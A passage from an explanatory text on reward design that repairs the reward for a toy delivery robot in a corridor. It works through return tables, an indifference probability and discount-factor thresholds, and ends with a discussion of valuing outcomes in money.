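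All these tests involved reaching a goal, and the objective is suited to little else. A penalty can't lower the maximum reward, so a car that hits a pedestrian and still arrives on time scores as well as one that drives carefully. Energy use and wear don't affect the score either. Once the agent has collected the highest reward available, none of its remaining actions can change its score.

### Repairing the corridor

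The delivery robot can now have a better objective. The repair keeps the original undiscounted rewards, −1 per step and 10 at the depot, and charges 5 more for leaving by the exit. These are the returns from the starting position:

| Steps to the depot, N | Deliver | Leave, original reward | Leave, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| 11 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| 12 | −2 | −1 | −6 |
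| 16 | −6 | −1 | −6 |
| 17 | −7 | −1 | −6 |

The robot used to give up on any trip longer than 11 steps. It now makes trips of up to 15 steps and leaves if the depot is more than 16 steps away. At exactly 16 steps, both choices have the same return. If the depot is blocked, leaving returns −6 and waiting forever returns minus infinity, so the robot leaves.

A designer could have found the original fault by comparing the returns of three runs in a 12-step corridor. Delivery should rank first, leaving second, and waiting for 100 steps last, but their returns were −2, −1 and −100 respectively. Delivery and leaving are in the wrong order, which is one of the three pairs, so the alignment score is 0.33. With the repaired reward, the returns are −2, −6 and −100, and the score is 1. The original reward would have passed in a four-step corridor, so the test should include the longest trip.

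The indifference point shows the same problem. Suppose the depot is sometimes locked, and the robot finds out only when it tries the door on its twelfth step. It then needs 12 more steps to reach the exit, for a total of −24 under the original reward and −29 under the repaired one. With the original reward, the equation gives p = 23/22, which is greater than 1, so the robot wouldn't set out even if it were sure the depot was open. With the repaired reward, p = 23/27, and the robot sets out if it is at least 85% confident that the depot is open.

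The reachability test marks every open position, so the robot can always deliver, and the reward must be what makes it quit. Only the exit is unmarked. It is a dead end, and the designer has to examine the reward for ending there. Solving the problem for every corridor length then shows the length at which the robot starts to quit.

Tiered Reward would repair the corridor differently, by treating the exit as an obstacle. Waiting forever totals −10 at γ = 0.9, so the extra penalty for leaving would have to exceed 9, or 99 at γ = 0.99. The robot would then never choose to leave, even if the depot were blocked and it had to wait forever. The penalty of 5 is deliberately too small to meet the tier condition, because leaving is sometimes the right thing to do.

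Discounting also affects the repair, which works only if γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.9 or 0.99, the robot makes trips of up to 15 steps and leaves at 16. At γ = 0.8, waiting forever totals −5, which is better than the −6 for leaving, so a robot with a blocked depot stays in the corridor.

It also assumes that the robot can tell when the depot is blocked, that every step carries the same penalty, and that leaving is harmless apart from the missed delivery. Most importantly, it assumes that the designer can put a number on how bad a failed delivery is. The added penalty of 5 raises the total for giving up from 11 to 16, equal to the penalty for 16 steps. If a step costs 10 cents in electricity and wear, this values an undelivered parcel at $1.60, which may be right for a snack but far too low for urgent medicine.

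Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit for such comparisons. Governments already use it even to value preventing deaths, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million per death in 2020. The people affected can dispute a dollar value more easily than a reward of −5 with no unit.
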